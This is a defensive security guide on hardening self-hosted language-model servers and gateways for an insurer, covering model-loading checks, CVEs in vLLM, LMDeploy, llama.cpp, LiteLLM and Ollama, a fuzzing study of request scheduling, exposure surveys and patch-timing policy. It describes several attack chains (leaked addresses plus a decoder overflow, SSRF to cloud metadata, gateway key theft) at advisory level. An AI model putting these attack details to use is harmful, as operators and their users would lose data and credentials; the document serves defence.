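Lists of forbidden names fail because they are never complete. More than a hundred packages on PyPI alone offer a way to run code, and an attacker needs only one that the scanner's developers overlooked. Lists of permitted names are stricter, but a scanner that checks only the name won't detect that the component behind it has been replaced.

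A scanner that examines only weights will also miss an attack through the configuration or the Python files. Five hours after the fake Llama model appeared in November, the same account published a model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

### A loading procedure

The insurer could use the following steps for every model, including new versions of one it already uses.

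1. **Choose the publisher, then the model.** Prefer a model that the runtime supports without code from the repository. Follow a link from the developer's own website, because lookalike names are common. Popularity proves little. Pluto Security mentions a malicious repository that reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

2. **Pin the revision.** Use the full commit identifier instead of a branch name such as "main", and enter it in the inventory with the file hashes. This protects against a later takeover of the account and against a brief switch like the one possible with diffusers. It doesn't help if the chosen revision was already malicious, and it doesn't cover code that the configuration fetches from a second repository.

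3. **Download only the necessary files.** These are usually the safetensors weights, the configuration, the tokenizer and the chat template. Leave out Python and pickle files. Search the configuration for references to other repositories, and compare the chat template with the original developer's version.

4. **Scan everything.** Stop if a scanner raises an alarm, but don't treat a clean result as approval.

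5. **Convert pickle files in a sandbox.** If the weights exist only in pickle form, use a temporary virtual machine with no network connection, no keys and no shared folders. Load the file there with a current PyTorch in weights-only mode, save the weights as safetensors, copy out only that file and delete the machine. If malicious code does run, it finds nothing to steal and nowhere to send it. It could still tamper with the result, so open the new file with the standard safetensors reader and test the model before using it. TensorRT conversions belong in the same kind of sandbox.

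6. **Load from an internal store.** Put the approved files on a read-only disk and block the server's access to Hugging Face. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* recommends much the same for the hard-coded setting in vLLM: load only trusted models, and restrict access to untrusted outside repositories.

7. **Keep trust_remote_code off.** If the insurer really needs a model that requires its own code, a programmer should read that code at the pinned revision. The model should then run on a separate server that holds no other secrets.

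8. **Check the loading software.** For the flaws described here, that means at least vLLM 0.22.0, Transformers 5.3.0, diffusers 0.38.0 and PyTorch 2.6.0, plus NVIDIA's update for TensorRT. Make sure that nobody has turned on Python's optimised mode, and clear the Transformers module cache before moving a machine from experiments to production.

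## Protecting a model server from hostile requests

The insurer's server now runs genuine software and a checked model, but it still has to process whatever people send it, including photographs and videos from claimants. A malicious request can attack the code that decodes a file, make the server connect to places it shouldn't, or reach a port or gateway function not meant for outsiders. Some requests can do harm even when every part of them is valid.

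### Decoding images and video

In February 2026, vLLM's maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-22778, which let an attacker run programs on a vLLM server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack combined two mistakes in how the server handled media.

Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses each time the program starts, a defence called ASLR (address space layout randomisation). An attacker who can overwrite memory usually has to know these addresses, and a wrong guess tends to crash the server. But when a client sent vLLM an invalid image, Pillow produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned that message to the client. According to NVD, the leaked address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8.

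The attacker could then use a heap overflow in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also store video frames. The decoder is part of FFmpeg, which vLLM gets through OpenCV, an image and video library whose Python package includes a compiled copy of FFmpeg. Like the decoders inside Pillow, that copy does not appear in pip's records.

On a desktop computer, somebody normally has to open a malicious file to trigger an overflow like this, which lowers the severity score. vLLM automatically opened any video that a client linked to, and a default installation requires no API key. The decoder flaw therefore got the worst rating for network access, required privileges and user involvement. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the combined attack a score of 9.8.

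Setting an API key did not protect the server, because one of its routes processed the video before checking the key. The flaw did not affect servers whose model doesn't accept video. vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the problem for people who install vLLM themselves, but several Red Hat products contain their own copy. NVD was still adding Red Hat's fixes to its record on 29 June, almost five months after the disclosure.

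Model servers need repeated upgrades because new flaws keep turning up in media handling. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that lets anyone exhaust a server's memory through the code for NVIDIA's Nemotron-VL vision model. It affects vLLM versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, including the 0.24.0 release in NVIDIA's 26.07 container image.

The insurer can reduce the risk from undiscovered flaws by decoding less on the model server. If claims handlers only need photographs, it should choose a model that doesn't accept video. A small separate program, with no keys and no network access, can convert each upload into a plain JPEG before it reaches the server. Someone who sent a malformed photograph would then be attacking the converter, where there is little to steal. A proxy in front of the server can also replace detailed error messages with a generic one, so that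 a leaked address never reaches the client.

### Making the server fetch the wrong address

LMDeploy is a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory for serving text and vision models. Before version 0.12.3, it downloaded images from any web address a client sent, including addresses that only the server could reach. Tricking a server into making such requests is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.5.

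Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a honeypot, a decoy server on which the security company ran a vulnerable copy of LMDeploy. The attacker sent ten requests in about eight and a half minutes. In the first, they tried to reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues temporary credentials. They used others to look for a Redis data store, a MySQL database and web services on the same machine, and one to check whether the server could contact an outside address. They also tried an administrative command that disconnects one part of an LMDeploy cluster from another.

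Sysdig saw the first attempt 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database on 21 April 2026. The advisory had been public on LMDeploy's own page since 18 April, and a CVE record had been public since 20 April, so the attacker may have had three and a half days. Sysdig counts from the later date because project pages are hard to search. Even three and a half days is too short for a company that installs updates once a month. No exploit code was public, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check, which Sysdig considers enough to build an attack. The incident involved one visitor to one decoy, so it doesn't show how many real servers were attacked.

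Version 0.12.3 rejects addresses on the private network and on the machine itself. Three other controls would have limited the damage even without the update:

- Amazon's newer metadata service, IMDSv2, gives out credentials only to programs that have first obtained a session token with a different type of request. An attacker who can only choose an address to download from can't make that request. Operators have to make the newer version compulsory, because a machine that still accepts the old one remains exposed. Sysdig rates this as the most worthwhile control against this type of flaw.
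- A firewall can restrict the server's outgoing connections to the few systems it needs, such as the store that holds the model files. It can't see connections that the machine makes to itself, so a database on the same machine still needs a password.
- The insurer's application can send the photograph itself instead of an address, and a proxy can reject any request that contains an address. If the server has to download images, vLLM has a setting, allowed-media-domains, that limits it to named sites.

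### Internal ports without a password

llama.cpp includes an optional RPC server that lets one machine use the processors of others to run a model too large for it alone. The server listens on port 50052 and has no authentication, so it accepts commands from anyone who can connect.

On 26 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, which lets an attacker crash llama.cpp's RPC server or run programs on it. The server should check that each copy operation stays inside the memory allocated to it. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the server skipped this check when the destination was a block of numbers with no elements. The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657, and build b12658 fixed it two days before the disclosure. As of 27 November, nobody had reported an attack.

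Faisal gives a score of 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3. The lower score comes from version 4.0 of the scoring system, so the two sources do not necessarily disagree about the danger.

The RPC server has had this kind of flaw before. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) describes another way to write to any address in the server's memory, also with a score of 9.8. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes a flaw, fixed in build b8492, that made the server skip all its checks if one field in the message was zero. The November flaw entered the code thousands of builds after that fix. llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. Operators should follow that warning and assume that the next build has a similar flaw.

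This does not affect people who run llama-server on a single machine and have never started the RPC server. They should update anyway, because in builds before b12604, anyone who can reach llama-server can hang it and exhaust its memory through a flaw in how it handles output formats.

Other projects have also assumed that nobody hostile can reach an internal port. LMCache, an add-on that lets several inference processes share stored results, unpickled messages from unauthenticated senders, much as the runtimes in the ShadowMQ case did. An attacker could run code on the machine if the operator had bound the service to an address other machines could reach. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that no fix existed. That is out of date, as OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists only versions from 0.3.9 up to but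 not including 0.5.6 as affected.

LMDeploy's cluster commands, which the attacker had tried on Sysdig's decoy in April, also lacked authentication. The April update fixed the image download but left these commands open. Seven months later, OffSeq's entry on LMDeploy (2026) described another command in the same group that lets anyone exhaust the proxy's memory without logging in.

The remedy for all three programs is to limit which machines can connect. Operators can set a service to listen on 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from programs on the same machine, rather than 0.0.0.0, which accepts them on every network the machine belongs to. Services that have to communicate across machines should run on a separate private network, with a firewall that admits only the other machines in the cluster. The insurer should test this by trying to connect from an ordinary office computer,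 because ports that Docker publishes for a container can bypass the host's own firewall rules.

### Attacks on gateways

The malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026 reached operators through normal download channels. In August, Microsoft (2026) described intruders who had broken into a genuine copy of LiteLLM over the network.

Microsoft thinks the intruders probably combined two flaws, though it has not confirmed this. The first was in a LiteLLM function for testing connections to outside tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for linking models to such tools. In affected versions, a logged-in user could make that function run any command on the gateway (CVE-2026-42271). The second flaw was in Starlette, the web framework underneath LiteLLM's server, and may have removed the need to log in (CVE-2026-48710). As with vLLM and FFmpeg, a mistake in a component that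 few operators had heard of made a flaw in the main program far more dangerous.

The intruders first read the gateway's environment variables, which held the model providers' keys, LiteLLM's master key and the password for its database. They then installed programs disguised as ordinary system services, removed other criminals' cryptocurrency miners and set up their own. They used the stolen password to copy the database tables that hold model settings and users' virtual keys. Finally, they added their own SSH key so they could return.

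Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that decoys run by the security company Zenity Labs received hundreds of exploit attempts on the day LiteLLM patched a remote code execution flaw. Bharat Threat Feed lists LiteLLM versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7 as affected by CVE-2026-42271, and recommends version 1.83.14 because of a separate set of flaws.

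Microsoft advises operators to treat a gateway as a store of the company's most sensitive secrets. The administration pages should not be reachable from the internet, and each team should have its own virtual key with a spending limit. The gateway's database account should be able to read only the tables it needs. The outgoing firewall that would have hampered the October malware would also have made it much harder for these intruders to send out the keys or join a mining pool.

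Microsoft also recommends using a managed secret store instead of environment variables. This stops the simplest kind of theft, but a gateway must hold a key in memory to use it. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers have queried LiteLLM's running process for its master key. Spending limits and quick revocation are therefore still necessary.

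Microsoft's report covers break-ins to two other programs that often run beside a gateway, RAGFlow and Kestra. RAGFlow searches a company's documents and passes the results to a model. The intruders changed it to send them every provider key entered afterwards, so if a company had replaced its keys without rebuilding the server, they would have received the new ones too. Several days before the takeover, someone had made the RAGFlow server fetch an outside address, as in the LMDeploy case. An alert on that connection could have given the company time to act. Kestra runs automated workflows, and the intruders used its access to Docker's control socket to read secrets from other containers on the machine. Operators should give a container access to that socket only if the container can't work without it.

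### Harm from valid requests

A server can also go wrong when every request it receives is valid, because it handles requests from different users together.

A graphics processor has to read the model's weights from memory for each token it produces, which is wasteful for a single user. Runtimes therefore batch requests, computing the next token for all of them in one pass, and new requests can join the batch between passes. A model also needs intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every earlier token in a text. The runtime stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, and requests that begin with the same instructions can share the stored results for that part. When a request finishes, the runtime gives its memory to another. An error in tracking which results belong to which request can cause the runtime to process one user's request using another user's data.

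In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors with a fuzzer called GRIEF. A fuzzer generates test inputs, observes what each one does and makes variations of the most revealing. Most fuzzers vary the content of a single input, but GRIEF varies a schedule of requests, changing when each arrives, how long it is, which ones share a beginning and which the client cancels. The researchers ran it for eight hours on each of vLLM and SGLang with a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the runtimes' developers have confirmed. Two have CVE numbers.

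| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or broken isolation between users | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These findings add up to 13, not 15, and the paper does not explain the difference. The confirmed ones do add up to 10.

A wrong answer is harder to detect than a crash, because a model's answers can vary without any fault. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability. Even when the server always picks the likeliest token, a tiny rounding difference can change the choice if two tokens are almost tied. GRIEF therefore repeats a suspicious set of requests under controlled conditions and finds the first token at which the old and new answers differ. It then calculates

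Δ = log p(new token) − log p(old token),

using the probabilities from the repeat. If the old token is still among the top candidates and Δ is below a small threshold, GRIEF dismisses the case as a near-tie. Otherwise it counts the difference as a fault. Suppose the old answer continued with "63" and the new one with "87". If the repeat gives "87" a probability of 41% and "63" a probability of 40%, Δ is about 0.02, and rounding could explain the change. If the probabilities are 95% and 0.01%, Δ is about 9.2, and rounding is not a plausible explanation. The rule misses a genuine fault that happens to change the answer at a near-tie, but it keeps false alarms low.

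The researchers tested how a corrupted cache affects users by giving a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school mathematics problems alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered one of the faults they had found. One problem asks how many baby outfits a woman has after receiving 24, then twice that number, then 15. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. When it ran alongside the trigger, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The answer was fluent and well formatted, and the server reported no error. The harmless request caused no such changes.

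The paper describes some of these wrong values as copied from another user's request, but one of its tests suggests a different explanation. When the researchers replaced the triggering text with two unrelated texts, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. The attacker's request seems to disturb the cache without supplying the wrong content. An attacker could therefore spoil other people's answers but, on this evidence, could not choose the content of those answers or read those people's requests. Spoiled answers could still harm an insurer, for example if a claim total is wrong and nobody rechecks it.

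The slowdown experiment used eight ordinary clients and one attacker on a vLLM server. The attacker repeatedly sent the same valid request, one at a time. Before the attack, ordinary requests received their first token after a median of 12.1 milliseconds. During 47 minutes of interference, only 16 ordinary requests received a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds. Service returned to normal once the attacker stopped. Zhao and colleagues report a 1,361-fold increase in delay, although their two medians give a factor of about 1,550. The near-total loss of service matters more than this ratio, which would probably be smaller for a large model because large models are slower to begin with.

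The cause was extra work for the CPU, not the GPU. One vLLM process directs the computing for all users, and the operating system kept interrupting it while the attacker's request was running. The attacker never had more than one request running at a time, so a per-user limit on simultaneous requests would not have helped. Limits on what a single request may ask for are a better defence, though the paper does not include the exact request.

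GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes. The crash involves LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that let one server offer several versions of a model. Under heavy load, a particular mix of requests for different adapters left SGLang with an incorrect record of its loaded adapters, and the process stopped. A fresh server crashed about ten seconds into a replay of the same 53 events. The log contained mostly normal activity just before the crash, so an operator would have had trouble finding the cause.

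All of these attacks require only ordinary access to the server. If the server requires a login, the operator can see who sent hostile requests, but a legitimate user can still send them. The most reliable protection is to run separate servers for groups that must not affect each other. If the insurer opened its assistant to claimants, it should serve them from a different server than its claims handlers.

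### How many servers are exposed

Counts of AI servers that anyone on the internet can reach vary widely. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 in September 2026. Only 2% of them, or roughly 700, required HTTP authentication. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported 175,000 servers running Ollama alone. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found about 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Cisco Talos had found 1,139 with the same search in September 2025.

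The counts measure different things. SentinelOne and Censys collected addresses over 293 days, so their total includes servers that were online only briefly and may include the same machine under several addresses. A Shodan search counts the servers Shodan currently lists. Mysterium VPN counted AI endpoints in general, not just Ollama. Any of the totals may include decoys like Sysdig's.

Part of the 22-fold rise between the two Shodan searches comes from Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. insecurestack plausibly argues that this can't explain the whole rise, but nobody has separated better detection from real growth, so the figures don't show how fast the number of exposed servers is growing.

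insecurestack examined 254 of the exposed Ollama servers in the EU and found that between 8% and 12% had a model running at any given moment. The idle servers still accept commands. Without logging in, anyone who can reach Ollama's interface can delete models, download new ones or create a model with hidden instructions. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine, and many of these servers became public because somebody changed one setting.

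None of these surveys covers servers inside company networks, so the insurer's server would not appear in them even if every computer in the office could reach its RPC port.

### A configuration checklist

The items are listed in the order the insurer should do them. The first few take little time and also protect against flaws that have no patch yet.

1. **Close every port that users don't need**, and test the result from another computer. This would have kept outsiders away from llama.cpp's RPC server, LMCache and LMDeploy's cluster commands, and would take exposed Ollama servers off the internet. It does not stop an attacker who already controls a machine on the permitted network.

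2. **Put a proxy with a login in front of the model server**, and let through only the routes that applications use. This would have blocked strangers from the vLLM video attack, including the route that ignored the API key. At the gateway, the same rule would have blocked outside access to LiteLLM's test function. The proxy needs prompt updates too.

3. **Install the fixed versions.** For the flaws described here, that means at least vLLM 0.25.0, llama.cpp b12658, LMCache 0.5.6 and LiteLLM 1.83.14, but never LiteLLM's malicious 1.107.0. The gateway also needs a repaired version of Starlette. LMDeploy 0.12.3 fixed the image download, but versions up to 0.18.0 still have the memory flaw, so its cluster commands must stay behind a firewall.

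4. **Block outgoing connections by default, and make IMDSv2 compulsory on Amazon's cloud.** These settings would have stopped the LMDeploy attacker from obtaining cloud credentials or contacting an outside address. They would also have hindered the theft of keys from LiteLLM.

5. **Switch off unused features.** Without video, the vLLM attack fails. Without image addresses, the LMDeploy attack fails. Without LoRA adapters, the SGLang crash can't happen.

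6. **Return generic error messages to clients** and keep the details in an internal log. This would have hidden the memory address that made the vLLM attack practical.

7. **Run each service with as few rights as possible.** Use an account without administrator rights, a database login limited to the necessary tables, and no access to Docker's control socket. This would not have kept the intruders out of LiteLLM or Kestra, but they would have found less to steal.

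8. **Limit what one request can ask for**, including the length of the input, the length and number of the answers, and the total running time. This may have prevented the vLLM slowdown. It won't stop every attack on memory, because some flaws use up memory before the server applies its limits.

9. **Separate users who must not affect each other.** Separate servers would have confined the corrupted answers, the slowdown and the crash that GRIEF found to the attacker's own group.

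10. **Set alerts for behaviour that is never normal.** A model server should not contact the metadata service unless it needs cloud credentials, and a gateway should not start a command shell. The first alert would have sounded at the LMDeploy attacker's opening request, and the second when the intruders ran their first commands on LiteLLM.

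## Deciding how quickly to upgrade

The insurer can fix most known flaws by installing a newer version, but inference projects release new versions so often that it has to decide which ones to install and how soon. vLLM has published a release about every two weeks since November 2025, according to Luu. Version 0.14.0 fixed a flaw that became public in January 2026, and by 4 June Li (2026), in *vLLM 0.22, DeepSeek V4, Max KV Cache Compression*, was advising readers on whether to move to 0.22. A server installed in January and never upgraded was eight releases behind by then, not counting patch releases. Version 0.22.0 alone included 459 code changes from 230 contributors, according to its release notes.

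Ollama's developers work faster still. Ollama (2026) published version 0.16.0 on 12 February, and HagiCode's *ollama*, a download mirror, lists 0.17.4 under 27 February.

### Why servers fall behind

A new runtime can force upgrades to PyTorch, CUDA and the driver, and each vLLM release accepts only one exact version of PyTorch. In 2025, vLLM 0.9.0 moved to PyTorch 2.7, which the project's *Releases* page described as a breaking change, and its standard package moved from CUDA 12.4 to 12.8. By July 2026, the project was building its NVIDIA packages for CUDA 12.9 and 13.0. If a new runtime requires a driver upgrade, the insurer must also retest everything else that uses the graphics processor.

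vLLM's own developers have trouble with this too. In version 0.22.1, vLLM corrected container images for CUDA 13 that included a component built for CUDA 12, which failed to load. The same release repaired the process for building images, which had broken while PyPI had one of FlashInfer's packages in quarantine.

New models prompt some operators to upgrade while others stay on older versions. Much of the work in vLLM 0.22.0 went into DeepSeek V4, so anyone who wanted to run that model well had a good reason to upgrade. An insurer that was happy with an older model had no such reason, although the release also fixed CVE-2026-41523, one of the flaws in how vLLM loads models.

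Fixes for older versions would make this easier, but vLLM's security records rarely list any. A server on 0.11 had to take months of unrelated changes to get the model-loading fix in 0.22.0. Some projects do patch older versions. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how the maintainers of uuid, a small JavaScript package, added one security fix to three older release lines in April 2026.

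Companies that use a vendor's copy of a runtime also have to wait for the vendor to update it. Intel released its container image of vLLM 0.21.0 on 26 June 2026, at least three weeks after vLLM 0.22 came out. Repo1's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, a proposed change in a US defence repository of container images, would move its copy of Ollama straight from 0.12.11 to 0.24.0.

### How far behind they are

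Few measurements of version lag have been published. In *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible*, the security company Malware Patrol reports finding more than 14,000 open Ollama servers and checking the versions of 4,400. Only about 7% ran the latest stable release, while four releases from the 0.5 series made up almost 38%. Malware Patrol gives no date, but the newest version it lists is 0.9.0, which suggests mid-2025. The most common model in the sample was a small DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at about the same time as the most common Ollama version, 0.5.7. Many owners probably installed Ollama to try the new model and never updated it.

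The 7% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. With a new release every week or two, a careful operator who tests each one for a week would usually count as out of date. Counting servers that still have an old flaw is a better measure. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reports that a February 2026 scan found 12,269 open Ollama servers. Roughly 1,000 of them, or 8%, still had CVE-2024-37032, a 2024 flaw that lets an attacker run programs with the highest privileges.

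Neither scan could reach servers behind a company firewall, so the scans don't show whether private servers are more up to date than open ones. People who leave a server open to the internet have already made one serious mistake and may also be worse than average at updating. But a company with a private server may feel less need to hurry, and many companies have approval procedures that slow every change. The insurer can measure its own lag by using its inventory to find the oldest security fix each machine lacks, then counting the days since that fix came out.

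### The Ollama memory leak

Ollama has no built-in login, and its developers have rejected several code contributions that would add one, recommending a proxy instead. LeakIX warned that anyone who can reach an open server will therefore be able to exploit the next flaw discovered. That same month, a researcher at the security company Cyera reported a serious flaw to Ollama.

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, which has a severity score of 9.1. A user can upload a GGUF file to Ollama and create a model from it, and Ollama can convert the weights to a different number format while doing so. The file gives a shape for each block of numbers, such as 3 by 3 by 3. Ollama multiplied these dimensions to work out how many numbers to convert, but it did not check that the file contained that many. If a file declared a million numbers and supplied only a few, Ollama kept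 reading into the adjacent memory and saved everything it read in the new model file. Go, the language of this part of Ollama, normally prevents such reads, but the developers had used a feature called "unsafe" that turns off the protection.

In Cyera's demonstration, three people were using a model on the same server. The leaked memory contained users' prompts, the standing instructions of other models and the machine's environment variables, where many operators keep access keys. An attacker could then use Ollama's function for uploading models to send the leaked data to an outside server. None of these steps required a login. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default, but LeakIX and insecurestack both describe users changing a setting to allow this.

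The repair was simple. Ollama now compares the declared number of elements with the size of the data before it converts anything. Telling people about the repair took much longer:

- **2 February 2026:** Cyera's researcher reported the flaw.
- **25 February:** Ollama's developers acknowledged it and shared a fix. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, writes that the fix shipped in version 0.17.1 that day. The developers asked the researcher to apply for a CVE number.
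- **26 February:** The researcher warned them that users would see no urgency in an update that nobody had marked as a security fix.
- **2 March:** The researcher applied to MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme.
- **26 April:** With the application still unresolved, the researcher turned to Echo, another organisation that can issue CVE numbers. Echo assigned one two days later.
- **1 May:** The CVE record appeared. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) quotes its wording, which covers every version before 0.17.1.
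- **5 May:** Cyera published its advisory, 69 days after the fix, although its timeline dates the technical report to 2 May.

For the first 65 of those days, scanners had no CVE to match against the insurer's inventory. An operator who upgraded only in response to advisories would have stayed vulnerable throughout, while anyone could have worked out the flaw from the fix in Ollama's public source code. Cyera does not mention any attacks during those weeks, but Ollama does not log requests by default, so many victims would have had no record of one. Operators who installed each release within two weeks had the fix by mid-March, even if they didn't know about the flaw. Those who upgraded in May also had to replace any keys that had been in the memory of a reachable server, because the keys might already have leaked.

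Fixes often come out before the advisories that explain them. Transformers 5.3.0 fixed a serious flaw three months before it was disclosed. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, found that about 83% of vulnerabilities had a fix before they were published, and that maintainers often release security fixes without labelling them. Some of this secrecy is justified because publishing a flaw before its fix helps attackers, but it protects only users who upgrade without being told why.

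### What a waiting period achieves

An operator who installs every release as soon as it appears gets silent fixes quickly but is also among the first to install a malicious release, such as October's altered LiteLLM package. A waiting period, often called a cooldown, makes the installer ignore versions younger than a set age, which gives others time to discover problems.

The idea became popular after Woodruff (2025) argued for it in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week.

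Santos-Grueiro reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, including the March attack on LiteLLM. Across the 12, attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases, half of which were online for about 3.1 hours or less. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because those 40 were all removed within two and a half days. The removal time of the other release is unknown. However, two of Woodruff's ten attacks lasted a week or more, and both collections contain only attacks that somebody noticed.

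Santos-Grueiro also tested an alternative to waiting. pnpm, a JavaScript installer, has an optional rule that refuses a release if the evidence of where it came from is weaker than for an earlier release. This rule would have caught 17 of the 41 malicious releases. Applied to PyPI, it would have missed the LiteLLM releases from March because the project had not yet published any such evidence, which a waiting period doesn't require. The rule also blocks semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer published by hand.

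*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that waiting works only because other people install the release first and suffer for it. If everybody waited a week, people might take a week longer to discover attacks. The March attack on LiteLLM supports this objection, since the malware was discovered because it crashed a user's machine. In the October attack, however, a security company's researcher reported the release within half an hour. The objection is much weaker if such companies examine new packages whether or not their customers install them.

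Few projects had adopted waiting periods by the spring of 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing dependency updates. In the ten months after GitHub added a waiting-period setting to Dependabot, 135 of the projects adopted it, and none had abandoned it completely by the end. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days, perhaps more because of their tools than because of evidence about attacks. Warnings from security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions that were purely for security, and one of these checkers, zizmor, flags any delay shorter than seven days by default. The study did not measure whether the delays stopped any attacks.

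Waiting has since become easier to set up. Recent versions of pip and uv, two common Python installers, can be set to ignore releases less than, for example, seven days old, and Dependabot now waits three days by default. Dependabot exempts security updates, but it identifies them by their advisories, so a security fix released without one is delayed like any other release.

### Three cases in numbers

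The table compares five policies in three real cases: the malicious LiteLLM release, which was on PyPI for 1 hour 43 minutes; the attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy, which came about 12.5 hours after the advisory reached GitHub's main database; and Ollama's silent fix. It assumes the insurer ran all three programs where attackers could reach them, and that the fixed version of LMDeploy was available when the advisory appeared.

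| Policy | Malicious LiteLLM release | LMDeploy attack | Ollama's silent fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install every release within an hour | Infected | Repaired 11 hours before the attack | Repaired the same day |
| Install the newest release once a day | 7% chance of infection | 52% chance of repair in time | Repaired within a day |
| Wait seven days for everything | Safe | Still vulnerable for 6.5 days after the attack | Repaired after 7 days |
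| Upgrade only for advisories, within six hours | Safe | Repaired 6 hours before the attack | Vulnerable for 65 days |
| Routine upgrade every two weeks with a seven-day wait; urgent fixes within six hours | Safe | Repaired 6 hours before the attack | Repaired after 7 to 21 days |

The percentages hold if the daily installation happens at a random time. The malicious release was available for 103 of the day's 1,440 minutes, which is 7%. The LMDeploy attack came 12.5 hours into the 24-hour period in which the installation could happen, so the fix would already have been installed in 52% of cases. Even a 7% risk matters because an infection can expose every key on the machine, and the insurer would run the same risk with each new attack.

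Only the last policy does reasonably well in all three cases, and it depends on someone seeing the advisory promptly. LMDeploy's own page had the advisory three days before GitHub's main database did, so the insurer should subscribe to each project's own announcements for the few programs that receive outside requests.

### The cost of haste

A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to the risks of urgent patching. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes failures within a week at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). An official publicly blamed urgent patching only for the NSA outage. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, had failed to restart after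 the patching that followed October's alert about flaws in the PHP programming language, but the agency itself referred to "scheduled routine maintenance."

Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a newspaper report that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused the US outages. The report relies on three unnamed people. Microsoft's failure doesn't fit this explanation well. The company traced it partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and waiting a few more days would not have revealed that defect.

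Companies do face pressure to upgrade quickly, though. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. No company can treat all 1,400 as emergencies, so companies need a way to identify the few that are urgent.

Inference runtimes can break in the same way. In May 2026, vLLM's developers needed two emergency releases within days of version 0.20.0. One problem broke OpenAI's gpt-oss model when it was split across several NVIDIA Blackwell processors, and the other badly slowed DeepSeek V4 on another NVIDIA system. At the time, nobody tested these models end to end on that hardware before a release. The project now tests 17 model and hardware combinations every night and for each release candidate. An insurer using a different combination still has to run its own tests, including checking whether the model's answers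 have changed.

### A rule for routine and urgent releases

The insurer could adopt the following rule, adjusting the numbers to its staff and its exposure.

1. **Upgrade routinely, whether or not there is an advisory.** Every two weeks, test and install the newest version that has been out for at least seven days. A silent fix then arrives within three weeks. If a release needed an emergency correction, as vLLM 0.20.0 did, go straight to the corrected version.

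2. **Treat an advisory as urgent if an attacker can reach the flaw.** The insurer should ask whether its servers use the faulty feature and who can send data to it. If outsiders can reach it without logging in, or if attacks have begun, close the port or switch off the feature within an hour or two. Then install the fix the same day.

3. **Wait one to three days for less urgent security fixes.** This suits flaws that only trusted staff can reach. Most malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's collection disappeared within a day.

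4. **Skip the waiting period for one exact version only.** Keep the other packages as they are, because an urgent upgrade that also fetches the newest version of every dependency could bring in a malicious one. Confirm the version number with a source outside the project, such as CERT/CC.

5. **Start with one server.** Give it few keys and no outgoing connections beyond those it needs, run the saved test requests, and then upgrade the rest. Keep the old image in case the new one fails, but remember that going back to it also brings back the flaw.

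6. **Keep the drivers recent.** If the insurer upgrades drivers and CUDA as part of its routine, an urgent runtime fix won't have to wait for them.

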